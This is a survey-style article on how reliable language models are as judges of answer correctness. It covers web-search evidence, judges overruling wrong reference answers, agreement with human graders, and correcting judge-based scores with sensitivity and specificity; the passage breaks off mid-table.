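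In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and two open models rated explanations of why a system had denied somebody's request. When asked whether the reasons were true, the judges gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and the ratings had almost no relation to how faithful the explanations were (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56). When asked the narrower question of whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna separated good advice from bad with an AUROC of 0.97. The judges were shown the case, so this was not a test of memory, but it suggests that "is this correct?" is a poor question to ask even a recent model.

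Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) report in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that a more expensive judge does not make up for missing evidence. They tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On the labeled claims of LLM-AggreFact, the best judge without the documents had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, while the worst judge with them had 0.775. This comparison slightly disadvantages judges without the documents, since the labels record whether a document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, a model revised its answers after feedback from a judge that saw the question but not the source. The revised answers were worse than the original ones.

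### What three search results add

Badshah and colleagues measured how much a web search helps a judge. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, each answered 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA contains quiz questions, NQ-Open comes from the Natural Questions set, PopQA includes many questions about little-known people and works, and HotpotQA's questions require more than one fact. Four small open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, judged every answer twice, first from memory and then with the top three web search results for the question. They saw only the title, address and a short snippet of each result. In theEt second round, the researchers instructed them to accept an answer that the results supported, reject one that the results contradicted, and otherwise use their best judgment.

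The table shows each judge's raw accuracy in percent, from memory and then with search results.

| Answers by | Judge | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 68 → 79 | 52 → 71 | 47 → 84 | 54 → 69 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 71 → 84 | 54 → 79 | **44 → 88** | 58 → 76 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 78 → 86 | 61 → 77 | 65 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 77 → 82 | 63 → 78 | 68 → 88 | 68 → 78 |
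| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-4B | 75 → 81 | 62 → 69 | 60 → 75 | 63 → 68 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 78 → 81 | 63 → 71 | 61 → 77 | 65 → 69 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 78 → 82 | 64 → 72 | 66 → 77 | 67 → 72 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 72 → 78 | 63 → 70 | 64 → 77 | 64 → 68 |

Search raised accuracy in all 32 cases, by 3 to 13 points on TriviaQA and by 11 to 44 points on PopQA. The larger gains on PopQA are what one would expect if small models remember popular trivia much better than obscure facts.

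Search results helped most when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, raising its accuracy from 44 to 88%. An accuracy of 44% is worse than flipping a coin, so the judge's errors were systematic, most likely because it accepted its own mistakes. A comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, a judge of the same size from another family, supports this. Without search results, the Llama judge was 6 to 24 points more accurate than Qwen3-8B on the Qwen model's answers, but on the Llama model's answers it ranged from 6 points less accurate to 3 points more accurate. With search results, the two judges were within 2 points of each other on the Qwen model's answers, so search seems to have removed most of the disadvantage of judging one's own work. However, two model families are too few to prove this.

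There are two reasons to be cautious about these gains. First, they are measured in raw accuracy, and the paper does not report what share of the answers was correct. If Qwen3-8B got only 20% of the PopQA questions right, a judge that rejected every answer would score 80%.

The other reason is that the prompt changed along with the evidence. Badshah and colleagues ran a control in which Qwen3-8B received the search prompt with no results in it. They measured coverage, the share of answers the system could judge while keeping its error rate at or below 20%. On HotpotQA, coverage was 5% from memory alone, 57% with the empty search prompt as a second step and 74% with real results. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59%, 83% and 100%. The paper's text reports 7% or less for the controls without retrieval on HotpotQA, but its table gives 57% for this one. More than half of the gain in coverage therefore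 came from the new prompt. Perhaps the empty slot made the judge more willing to reject answers, though the experiment can't show this. The accuracies in the table above have no such control, so some of those gains may also come from the prompt.

Asking the judge whether its first verdict was correct, without a new prompt or new evidence, hardly helped. Coverage on HotpotQA rose only from 5% to 7%.

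### Labels made by another model

Badshah and colleagues scored the judges against labels from another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, not from people. Qwen2.5-7B labeled each answer by whether it meant the same as the dataset's reference answers. A judge's "accuracy" in this experiment is therefore its agreement with a second model that had access to the references.

Such labels are usually too strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared reference-based verdicts with human judgments on 624 answers. It found 5 wrong acceptances and 66 wrong rejections, the latter mostly because the list of reference answers was incomplete, as it is for "Jicheng". At that rate, about one label in nine would be wrong, and a perfect judge would score only about 89% against these labels. The rate surely differs between datasets, but a judge that scores 88% may be closer to perfect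 than it looks, or may be repeating some of the labels' mistakes.

The study also looked at 26 answers that human annotators found factually correct but that Wang and colleagues' dataset labels as incorrect based on its references. Judges that had only the references gave these answers mean scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that had retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Retrieval can thus help a judge recognize correct answers that the references miss, but an experiment that treats the references as the truth counts this as an error.

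The labels may also overstate the benefit of retrieval. A web search for a quiz question tends to return the best-known answer, which is probably the one in the reference list, so searching brings the judge closer to the references whether or not other answers are correct too. The labeling model also comes from the same family as three of the four judges and one of the answering models, so it may misread some answers in the same way they do.

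The choice of labels can greatly change the results. With errors limited to 15%, Qwen3-14B's coverage on NQ-Open fell from 56% to zero when the labels came from exact matching. The judge's verdicts hadn't changed, but exact matching counted many correct verdicts as errors.

### Judges that plan their own searches

A single search for the original question is the simplest form of retrieval. More elaborate systems let the judge write its own queries and search again if the first results are not enough. An early example is SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues described in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE checks a long response in four steps:

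1. A language model splits the response into self-contained facts, as in checking against a supplied document.
2. It drops facts that are irrelevant to the question.
3. For each remaining fact, it writes a Google query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query.
4. After a set number of searches, it decides whether the results support the fact.

SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE to be right in 76. SAFE was also more than 20 times cheaper than the annotators.

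SAGE (Search-AuGmented Evaluation), which Badshah, Emami and Sajjad presented in July 2026, applies the same idea to answers to open questions. The judge acts as an agent, choosing its own actions. It searches for evidence about the answer, combines what it finds, and searches again.

Repeated searching takes a lot of computation. If a response contains 30 facts and each takes five searches, the judge needs 150 searches and at least as many language model calls. The searches for one fact also have to run one after another, because each query depends on the previous results. The single-search method needs only one search and one further verdict per answer. In their later paper, Badshah and colleagues point out that systems such as SAGE often search for every answer, including those the judge could have settled from memory. They propose searching only when the judge's uncertainty is above a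 calibrated threshold.

The extra searches should help most when the first query fails, but models may not recover well from that. In *Look It Up* (2025), built-in web search made models more accurate at answering questions, but they did poorly once the first query had failed, and they became overconfident after searching. Although these models were answering questions rather than judging answers, a judge that writes its own queries has to do much the same work.

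What the judge searches for also matters. A search for the question tends to find the usual answer, and may return nothing about an unusual one that is also right. A search for the claim itself is more likely to find evidence for "Jicheng", but also more likely to find pages that repeat a false claim.

### When search results mislead

In Badshah and colleagues' experiment, search sometimes failed to correct a judge's wrong verdict. Some questions were so ambiguous that the search results were about something else. In other cases, the snippets were on the right subject but lacked the one fact the judge needed. Sometimes the snippets included the fact and the judge still got it wrong, for example by rejecting an answer because its exact words did not appear in them.

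Adding more results did not fix this. At an error limit of 20%, Qwen3-8B's coverage on the Llama model's PopQA answers was 48% with three results, 41% with six and 36% with nine. Coverage barely changed on the other three datasets. Extra results are usually less relevant, and irrelevant text can make models less accurate. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered 32% of questions correctly with no supporting material and 20% with irrelevant material, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 45% to 20%. Judges can also be misled. In a task where the judge had to mark errors in a text, a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. But the most relevant 11% of the right source let a judge find 98% as many errors as the full source did, so a short snippet can be enough if it contains the relevant part.

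Outdated pages are harder to notice. One of Badshah and colleagues' questions asks which North African country's flag is just green, and the reference answer is Libya. Libya replaced that flag in 2011, and the top search result describes it in the past tense as the flag of the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya. The judge used this result to reject "Chad", which was never the right answer. But it might well have accepted "Libya", and that verdict would have matched the label even though the answer is out of date.

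Search results also change over time. About three months after the first search, Badshah and colleagues repeated it for the 2,000 TriviaQA questions and the 2,000 HotpotQA questions. They measured the overlap between the old and new top three pages as the number of shared pages divided by the number of distinct pages across the two lists. It averaged 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA. The new pages made little difference to the verdicts overall, and the error rate on TriviaQA went from 16% to 15%. Different pages apparently work about equally well for checking well-documented facts.

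For other questions, the retrieved pages disagree or are false. *SealQA* collects questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results, and even the strongest reasoning models its developers tested did poorly on them. Germain's invented hot-dog contest shows how easy it is to plant a false answer on a subject that hardly anyone else has written about. A separate problem is how a judge responds when such a page contradicts its own knowledge.

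The judge sometimes becomes less certain when the evidence is poor. Badshah and colleagues measured the uncertainty (predictive entropy) of Qwen3-8B's verdicts on its own answers before and after the search. Search lowered the uncertainty for most answers, but raised it for 14% on PopQA, 20% on TriviaQA, 28% on NQ-Open and 29% on HotpotQA. The average rise was 0.10 to 0.12, about the same as when the judge's probability for its verdict falls from 99% to 96%. Rises were most common on NQ-Open and HotpotQA, where the snippets were often only partly relevant or the sources disagreed.

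Retrieval can be useful even when it makes a judge less certain. A judge that was confidently wrong about Steve Carell, for example, should become less sure when it reads about Johnny Depp. A clear but false page is more dangerous because it can make the judge more certain of a wrong verdict.

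## What does a judge do when its knowledge contradicts the text it is given?

A reference answer or a document can contradict what a judge learned in training. A judge instructed to grade by the reference should do so even when the reference is false. *Judging Against the Reference* replaced correct references with wrong ones to test whether judges follow this rule.

### Swapping the reference

The January 2026 experiment used up to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. Two of them, NQ-Open and PopQA, appeared in the last section. SciQ contains science questions, and FreshQA includes questions whose answers change over time. In a random swap, the researchers replaced a question's reference answer with one of the same type, such as a person or a number, from another question in the same dataset. GPT-4o then wrote one answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed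 with the swapped reference. Each judge graded both answers against both references, which makes four pairings.

One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference answer is Shere Khan, and the swapped one is Bing Russell, an American actor. The table compares a judge that follows the reference with one that uses the true answer instead.

| Reference | Answer | Verdict by the reference | Verdict by the truth |
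|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | correct | correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | incorrect | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | incorrect | correct |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | correct | incorrect |

The two judges differ only when the reference is wrong. The study therefore measures an accuracy gap,

$$\text{gap} = \text{ACC}^{o} - \text{ACC}^{s},$$

where $\text{ACC}^{o}$ is the judge's accuracy with the original references and $\text{ACC}^{s}$ its accuracy with the swapped ones. In both cases, the right verdict is the one that follows from the reference. A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero, and one that always goes by the truth has a gap of 100 points. A judge that rejects everything also has a gap of zero, with 50% accuracy on both sides, so the gap has to be read together with the accuracies.

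Here are the results for seven of the thirteen judges on SciQ with random swaps, in percent. The last two columns show the two halves of the accuracy with swapped references.

| Judge | Original references | Swapped references | Gap | Rejects the true answer | Accepts the matching answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 48.7 | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 2.3 | 91.8 | 98.8 |
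| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 59.8 | 42.1 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 44.3 | 91.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 40.0 | 24.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 13.8 | 74.6 | 94.4 |

(For the last judge, the published halves average 84.5%, slightly below the published total.)

With swapped references, GPT-4o came close to rejecting every answer, and its accuracy was about what a judge would get by doing so. It usually rejected "Shere Khan"-type answers, which did not match the reference, but it also rejected 86% of the answers that did match. It seems to have accepted only answers that were both true and matched the reference.

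The reasoning versions of the Qwen models, which work through a problem before they answer, made the opposite mistake of accepting answers they should have rejected. The 4-billion-parameter version accepted nearly all the answers that matched the reference, but also 76% of the true answers that contradicted it. Its overall accuracy is close to that of the version without reasoning, but the two would distort grades in opposite directions.

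### Do stronger judges follow the reference?

*Judging Against the Reference* concludes that greater capacity does not fix the problem, and calls it a fundamental limitation of current judges. Its results support this only for increases in model size, and only among models that answer without reasoning first. On SciQ, the gap for Qwen-2.5 was 42 points with 7 billion parameters, 49 with 32 billion and 58 with 72 billion. For Llama-3.1, it shrank from 48 points with 8 billion parameters to 41 with 70 billion.

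GPT-5 is an exception to the general conclusion. Its gap was at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets, so the problem is not a fundamental limitation of all judges. Among the Qwen-3 models, reasoning cut the gap from 49 to 14 points at 30 billion parameters but only from 44 to 40 at 4 billion, so size seemed to help once the model could reason. The test included only three reasoning models, so it is hard to say how much size and reasoning each contribute.

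### Evidence that knowledge is the cause

A judge could fail this test because it misunderstands the instructions. To rule this out, the researchers took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The gap on NQ-Open nearly vanished, so the judges could evidently make the comparison when the new reference matched their own answers.

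This result is less clear-cut than it looks. On these questions, the original reference contradicted the judge. If judges always preferred their own beliefs, they should have done worse with the original references than with the swapped ones, but they did about equally well with both. Perhaps they held these beliefs only weakly, since they tended to get these questions wrong. Some of the conflicts were also small. In one, GPT-4o answered "secularism" and the reference was "separationism".

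Other comparisons also suggest that the judges' knowledge causes the gaps. The researchers replaced the names of people in the references with either famous or obscure names, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views. Famous names produced larger gaps for every judge. A model has a lot of information about Dwayne Johnson, including that he did not play the Elephant Man, but it may have none that contradicts a reference naming Jeong Ji-u as the father of a Malaysian politician. On FreshQA, the gaps were smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly, than for facts that never change.

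The gap also depends on how plausible the wrong reference is. For the plausible swaps, GPT-5 wrote wrong answers that a person might give, such as that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers (the original reference is "volcanoes"). The researchers kept only the swaps that all thirteen judges considered wrong, so these references also contradicted the judges' knowledge. Yet GPT-4o's gap on SciQ fell from 49 points with random swaps to 22 with plausible ones, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 60 to 13. Real mistakes in references are usually more like the plausible swaps, so the random swaps probably overstate how often judges would overrule a reference in practice.

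### Changing the prompt

The study's standard prompt already defines a correct answer as one that contains the important information in the "gold target", meaning the reference. The researchers also tested GPT-4o with four variants of this prompt and with one from the 2023 study by Kamalloo and colleagues. The table gives the accuracy gap in points.

| Prompt | SciQ, random swaps | Average of four datasets, random swaps | Average of four datasets, plausible swaps |
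|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49 | 36 | 14 |
| Direct order to follow the reference | 34 | 24 | 12 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49 | 34 | 16 |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | 66 | 39 | 8 |
| Majority of several reasoned verdicts | 65 | 41 | 6 |
| Kamalloo and colleagues' prompt | 74 | 49 | 26 |

The direct order was that the judge must not overrule the gold target, which "may differ from your own knowledge." This helped the most with random swaps, but about two thirds of the gap remained. The worked examples hardly helped, even though they showed the judge how to grade against absurd references. The gap was largest with the prompt from Kamalloo and colleagues, who wanted the judge to use its own knowledge.

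Written reasoning helped with plausible swaps but hurt with random ones. The researchers read 50 cases in which GPT-4o gave the right verdict without reasoning and the wrong one with it, and in all 50 the reasoning drew on outside knowledge. In the Mowgli case, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked "Bing Russell" incorrect. So, at least for these swaps, asking a model to explain its verdict first does not have the same effect as using a model trained to reason.

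The study suggests training judges on examples where the right verdict contradicts their knowledge, but doesn't test this. An earlier project, *JudgeLM* (2023), trained a judge with reference answers and reported that users could then change its preferences without further training by changing the reference. Its example shows that a trained judge can respond to the reference, but doesn't show that it would follow one that contradicts its knowledge.

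### Conflicts with a longer passage

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) studied the same kind of conflict in models that answer questions from a passage. They first asked each model about two competing answers, using several wordings, and kept the questions where it consistently accepted one and rejected the other. They then gave the model a passage that supported its belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model believes an asteroid impact made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party.

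When told to answer only from the passage, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with passages that implausibly contradicted its knowledge than with passages that agreed with it. Sun and colleagues describe this as the largest drop among the six models, but their full results include a larger one, about 46 points for Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-5.2 also had trouble ignoring a passage. When told to answer only from its own knowledge, it was right 89% of the time with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 34% with a plausible contradiction, and 72% with an implausible one. Conflict had much less effect on how well all the models copied a relevant sentence from the passage.

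Stronger wording did not solve the problem here either. In a test with two small models, it changed their overall accuracy but not the order of the results across types of passage. However, repeating a contradicting passage several times made models rely on it more, sometimes more than adding an explanation did. None of these studies tried giving a judge the reference several times, which would be easy to test.

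GPT-5.2's drop of 31 points is much larger than GPT-5's gap of 2 or 3, but the two models did different tasks. GPT-5 compared an answer with a short reference, while GPT-5.2 had to read a passage and choose among several options. The amount of reasoning may also have differed. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model does no reasoning by default, whereas Microsoft's documentation page *ReasoningEffort type* gives medium effort as the default for models before GPT-5.1. If both research teams kept the defaults, GPT-5 reasoned before each verdict and GPT-5.2 did not. This explanation would fit the difference between the two versions of Qwen-3-30B, but it remains a guess until somebody tests GPT-5.2 as a judge with reasoning on and off.

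Sun and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more biased as judges, but they tested only GPT-4o. It graded 50 answers and agreed with people slightly less than people agreed with one another (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 against 0.90). One question was whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist, and the reference answer was "Yes". The graded answer was also yes, but it repeated advice from an absurd passage to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its instructions were to assume that the reference was right and to allow false details. The model's training to avoid harm may have influenced this grade as much as its knowledge did.

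### Should a judge overrule a wrong reference?

Whether a judge should follow the reference or its own knowledge depends on what the grade is for. A benchmark compares systems by a common standard, and a judge that replaces some references with its own answers makes an unreported change to that standard. Some datasets deliberately use false references to test whether a system can reason from an invented fact. A reference may also be newer than the judge's training data. If a country has just elected a new president, a judge that relies on its training may reject the new president's name or accept the former president's.

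A judge may also overrule a reference for a good reason. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference assumed that the user wanted to know who played the girl in the 2003 film. The system replied that the two characters have no names, which answers a more obvious reading of the question, and the judge accepted it. This verdict was wrong according to the reference, but many people would probably have agreed with it.

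Wrong references can also spread. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, reappear in later benchmarks built from them, sometimes in many variants. If a judge detects such a mistake, it should be reported.

Letting a judge act on its own belief is risky. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges answered each question themselves and used their answer as the reference. Their verdicts improved when that answer was right and got worse when it was wrong, because they then marked down correct answers. A judge that is confidently wrong would overrule correct references in the same way, and other judges with the same false belief would probably agree with it.

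A simple way to avoid this is to ask the judge for two labels, one for whether the answer matches the reference and one for whether the reference looks wrong. Only the first counts towards the score. If the reference looks wrong, the question goes to a person. GPT-4o's reasoning about Mowgli contained enough information for both labels, but the prompt allowed only one verdict. The swapped-reference study did not test this approach, so it is unclear how much of the gap a second label would remove.

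*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested something like the second label on its own. OpenAI's o1 received a question, its answer key and several sample responses, and labeled the question valid or invalid with a short reason. On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, 98% of the questions it called invalid were invalid. Of the roughly 30 invalid questions that people found, about 28 had problems with the automatic grading and only one had a wrong answer key. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well a model can find wrong references.

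If the purpose is to find out whether answers are true, the reference can be one piece of evidence among several. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* does this with a grader called FactForm. A model fills in separate fields for how the answer relates to the reference, what retrieved evidence shows, and what the model itself believes. A program then calculates a score from 0 to 1:

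1. An answer that matches the reference gets 1.
2. If the answer differs from the reference, it gets 1 if the evidence supports it and 0 if the evidence contradicts it.
3. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the model's own belief counts. The answer gets 0.75 if the model thinks it is correct, 0.5 if it is unsure, and 0 if it thinks the answer is incorrect.

When the reference answer is "Peking", the answer "Jicheng" would score 1 if the retrieved text gave it as an old name for Beijing, and 0.75 if that fact was missing from the text but part of the model's own knowledge. A false statement about what the question asks cuts the score to a quarter, even when the answer matches the reference. The model's overall estimate that the answer is right makes up a tenth of the final score.

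This order makes sense because a match with the reference is much better evidence that an answer is true than a mismatch is that it is false. In a sample from Wang and colleagues' dataset, about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were factually correct, but only about 4% of those marked correct were factually wrong. On 384 answers that people had checked for truth, FactForm's balanced error (the average of its mean errors on correct and incorrect answers) was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best grader that saw only the references. Without any retrieved evidence, FactForm's error was 0.087, still lower than that grader's, so a judge's own knowledge can be useful if it is used only after a mismatch.

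However, FactForm gave more credit to wrong answers than the best reference-only judge did, and it had a higher error on answers that the dataset marked correct (0.244 against 0.192). When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, FactForm's balanced error was no lower than that of the simpler graders. Following the references is probably better when they are complete and up to date.

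## How often is a single judge wrong, and how does that distort a score?

Most grading is easier than the tests with false references, because the reference is usually right and the judge only has to compare the answer with it. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models on this kind of grading.

### Agreement with human graders

The test used 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets covering reading comprehension, technical support, company documents and other subjects. Three trained experts compared each answer with a reference. They gave it 1 if it fully answered the question, 0.5 if it partly did, and 0 if it failed to or got the facts wrong. Each model graded the same answers with two prompts, one showing the reference first and the other showing the answer first, and its final grade was the average of the two.

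The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts was 0.801. For nine of the 54 judges, the table shows the judge's average kappa with the three experts and the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts' average grade.

| Judge | Correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.880 | 0.811 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.874 | 0.806 |
| *Two experts* | | *0.801* |
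| GPT-4.1 | 0.862 | 0.792 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.847 | 0.768 |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 0.809 | 0.720 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.670 | 0.532 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.020 | 0.005 |

By the study's criteria, half of the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, or better. Another nine had a correlation of at least 0.8, but their kappa was too low. A judge can have a high correlation even if it is consistently too harsh or too lenient. In an illustration from the paper, a judge that grades every answer 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of only 0.45.

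A kappa above 0.801 doesn't show that a judge is better than an expert. A judge that always gave the majority grade would agree with the individual experts more than they agree with one another, even if the outvoted expert had noticed a real problem. Han and colleagues leave open whether the top four judges are more reliable than people or just miss fine distinctions. The top two judges may also have had an advantage, because the answers came from Llama and Mixtral models, the same families as those judges.

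In two newer studies, a judge given reference answers still got about one verdict in ten wrong. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as judges of 64,824 solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. A program determined the right verdict by comparing each final answer with the key. The best judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with official answers to legal questions agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers.

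### Easy answers and hard ones

An average like this depends heavily on how many of the answers are easy to judge. In the experiment by Laddha and colleagues, the top judges were right on 92 to 97% of the mathematics solutions but only 76 to 80% of the answers to HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

The mathematics figures are also less impressive than they look. The two models that wrote the solutions solved 95% and 82% of the problems in GSM8K, so a judge that accepted every GSM8K solution would have been right about 89% of the time.

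Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are easy to judge and 100 are hard. A judge that is right on 98% of the easy ones and guesses on the hard ones, getting half of them right, gives 882 + 50 = 932 correct verdicts, an accuracy of 93%. If two good systems both answer the easy questions correctly, they differ only in the 100 hard answers, where the judge is guessing.

*JudgeBench* consists of difficult pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. According to Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, judges' accuracy on it ranged from near chance to around 80%.

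### Accepting wrong answers

Judges often make one kind of mistake more than the other. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge all the feedback. The team checked the verdicts on six of the models' feedback against labels from human experts. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

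Only about 7.5% of the labeled feedback was invalid, so a judge could accept most of it and still have high accuracy. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would have an accuracy of 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25, or about 91%, slightly below the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at catching invalid feedback, with a specificity of 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge.

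This task differs from factual question answering because there are many valid ways to comment on a program, and the judge has to work out what the student was trying to do. The closest equivalent for factual questions is Fiedler's test on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions and wrote out their reasoning. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received the question and the reasoning, but not the answer key or the final answer, and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The table gives their sensitivity and specificity in percent.

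| Subject | Answers by | Mistral Large, sensitivity | Mistral Large, specificity | Gemma 4 31B, sensitivity | Gemma 4 31B, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Gemma 3 | 86 | 28 | 77 | 62 |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 84 | 34 | 85 | 64 |
| Biology | Gemma 3 | 75 | 35 | 75 | 44 |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 99 | 40 | 98 | 55 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 3 | 89 | 51 | 88 | 76 |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 95 | 57 | 92 | 75 |
| Engineering | Gemma 3 | 71 | 64 | 48 | 89 |
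| | Qwen 2.5 | 65 | 80 | 51 | 92 |

Mistral Large accepted about seven in ten of the wrong law answers. Gemma 3 answered 33.4% of the law questions correctly, but Mistral Large scored it at 72.3%.

Some judges are too strict. Gemma 4 31B rejected about half of the correct engineering answers. In *Beyond Case Law*, people found 72.0% of the answers correct, but the judge accepted only 62.1%. Its sensitivity works out to 85% and its specificity to 97%. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. Having an official answer probably helps a judge catch mistakes and makes it more likely to reject anything that falls short of that answer.

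Some of these errors may come from how the tests label answers. Fiedler's test counts an answer as correct if its final result is right, even if the reasoning is faulty, so a judge that rejects the faulty reasoning is marked wrong. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) examined a similar mismatch. It labeled answers by whether they repeated a particular false claim, while the judges looked for any factual error. Reviewers checked 25 answers that avoided the false claim but that a judge had flagged. In 22 of them the judge had found a different, real error, two had the wrong label, and one was unclear. None was a definite false alarm, but with only 25 cases, the true share of false alarms could still be as high as 12%.

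### What else can change a verdict

*Who wrote the answer.* Badshah and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B judged its own answers 6 to 24 points less accurately than a judge from another family did. The same may not be true when the judge and the answering model are different models from one family. In Fiedler's data, Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large both judged answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large is related to neither, so if Gemma 4 favored its relative, it should have rated Gemma 3 higher relative to Qwen 2.5 than Mistral Large did. It did so by about one point in mathematics and biology, but it rated Gemma 3 relatively lower in law and engineering, by 7 and 8 points. Fiedler did not design the experiment to test for family preference, but the results show no sign of a consistent one.

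*The order of the text* matters most when a judge compares two answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred whichever answer came second, and estimated the effect at −0.84. If that number is in log-odds, as is usual in models of paired comparisons, GPT-4o-mini would choose the second of two equally good answers about 70% of the time. A judge that grades one answer at a time can't have this bias, but it may still react to whether the reference or the answer comes first. This is why Han and colleagues used both orders.

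Some changes to the wording of a judge's prompt barely affect its accuracy. Laddha and colleagues gave their top judges six different personas, including a strict one and a lenient one, and accuracy varied by no more than 0.55%. Changing the form of the verdict had a much larger effect. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, Qwen3-4B was right 71% of the time when it had to reply in one word and 95% when it could reason first. On mathematics, 8 of 13 judges were more accurate with one-word verdicts, by 2 to 7 points on individual datasets. The one-word prompt also told the judge to look only at the final answer, so the amount of reasoning wasn't the only difference between the prompts.

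A judge can give different verdicts when it is run twice on the same input. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, the judge's probability of preferring a given answer was between 20% and 80% for 43% of the answer pairs. Two runs on such a pair disagree between 32% and 50% of the time, so at least 14% of all pairs would get different verdicts on two runs. These were preferences between answers, and verdicts on factual correctness may be more stable. Fiedler found Gemma 4 31B consistent enough to run only once on each answer, but ran Mistral Large five times on each test answer because its verdicts varied.

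Text written to influence a judge, for example by using an assertive tone or appealing to authority, can also make the judge accept answers more often. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong judges remain susceptible to such biases.

### From the judge's score to the true rate

The share of answers that a judge accepts can differ widely from the share that are correct, but people often report the first as if it were the second. Anyone who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can calculate one share from the other.

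Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers, $s$ the judge's sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. The judge accepts a share $s$ of the correct answers and a share $1-c$ of the incorrect ones, so the share it accepts overall is

$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-c) = (1-c) + \theta(s+c-1).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected score:

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. It requires $s + c > 1$, which means the judge must accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

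The table shows the scores that three judges would produce. The lenient judge has the sensitivity of 0.96 and specificity of 0.25 from the programming study. The middle judge, with 0.9 and 0.7, is an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The strict judge is the legal one, with 0.85 and 0.97.

| True rate | Lenient judge | Middle judge | Strict judge |
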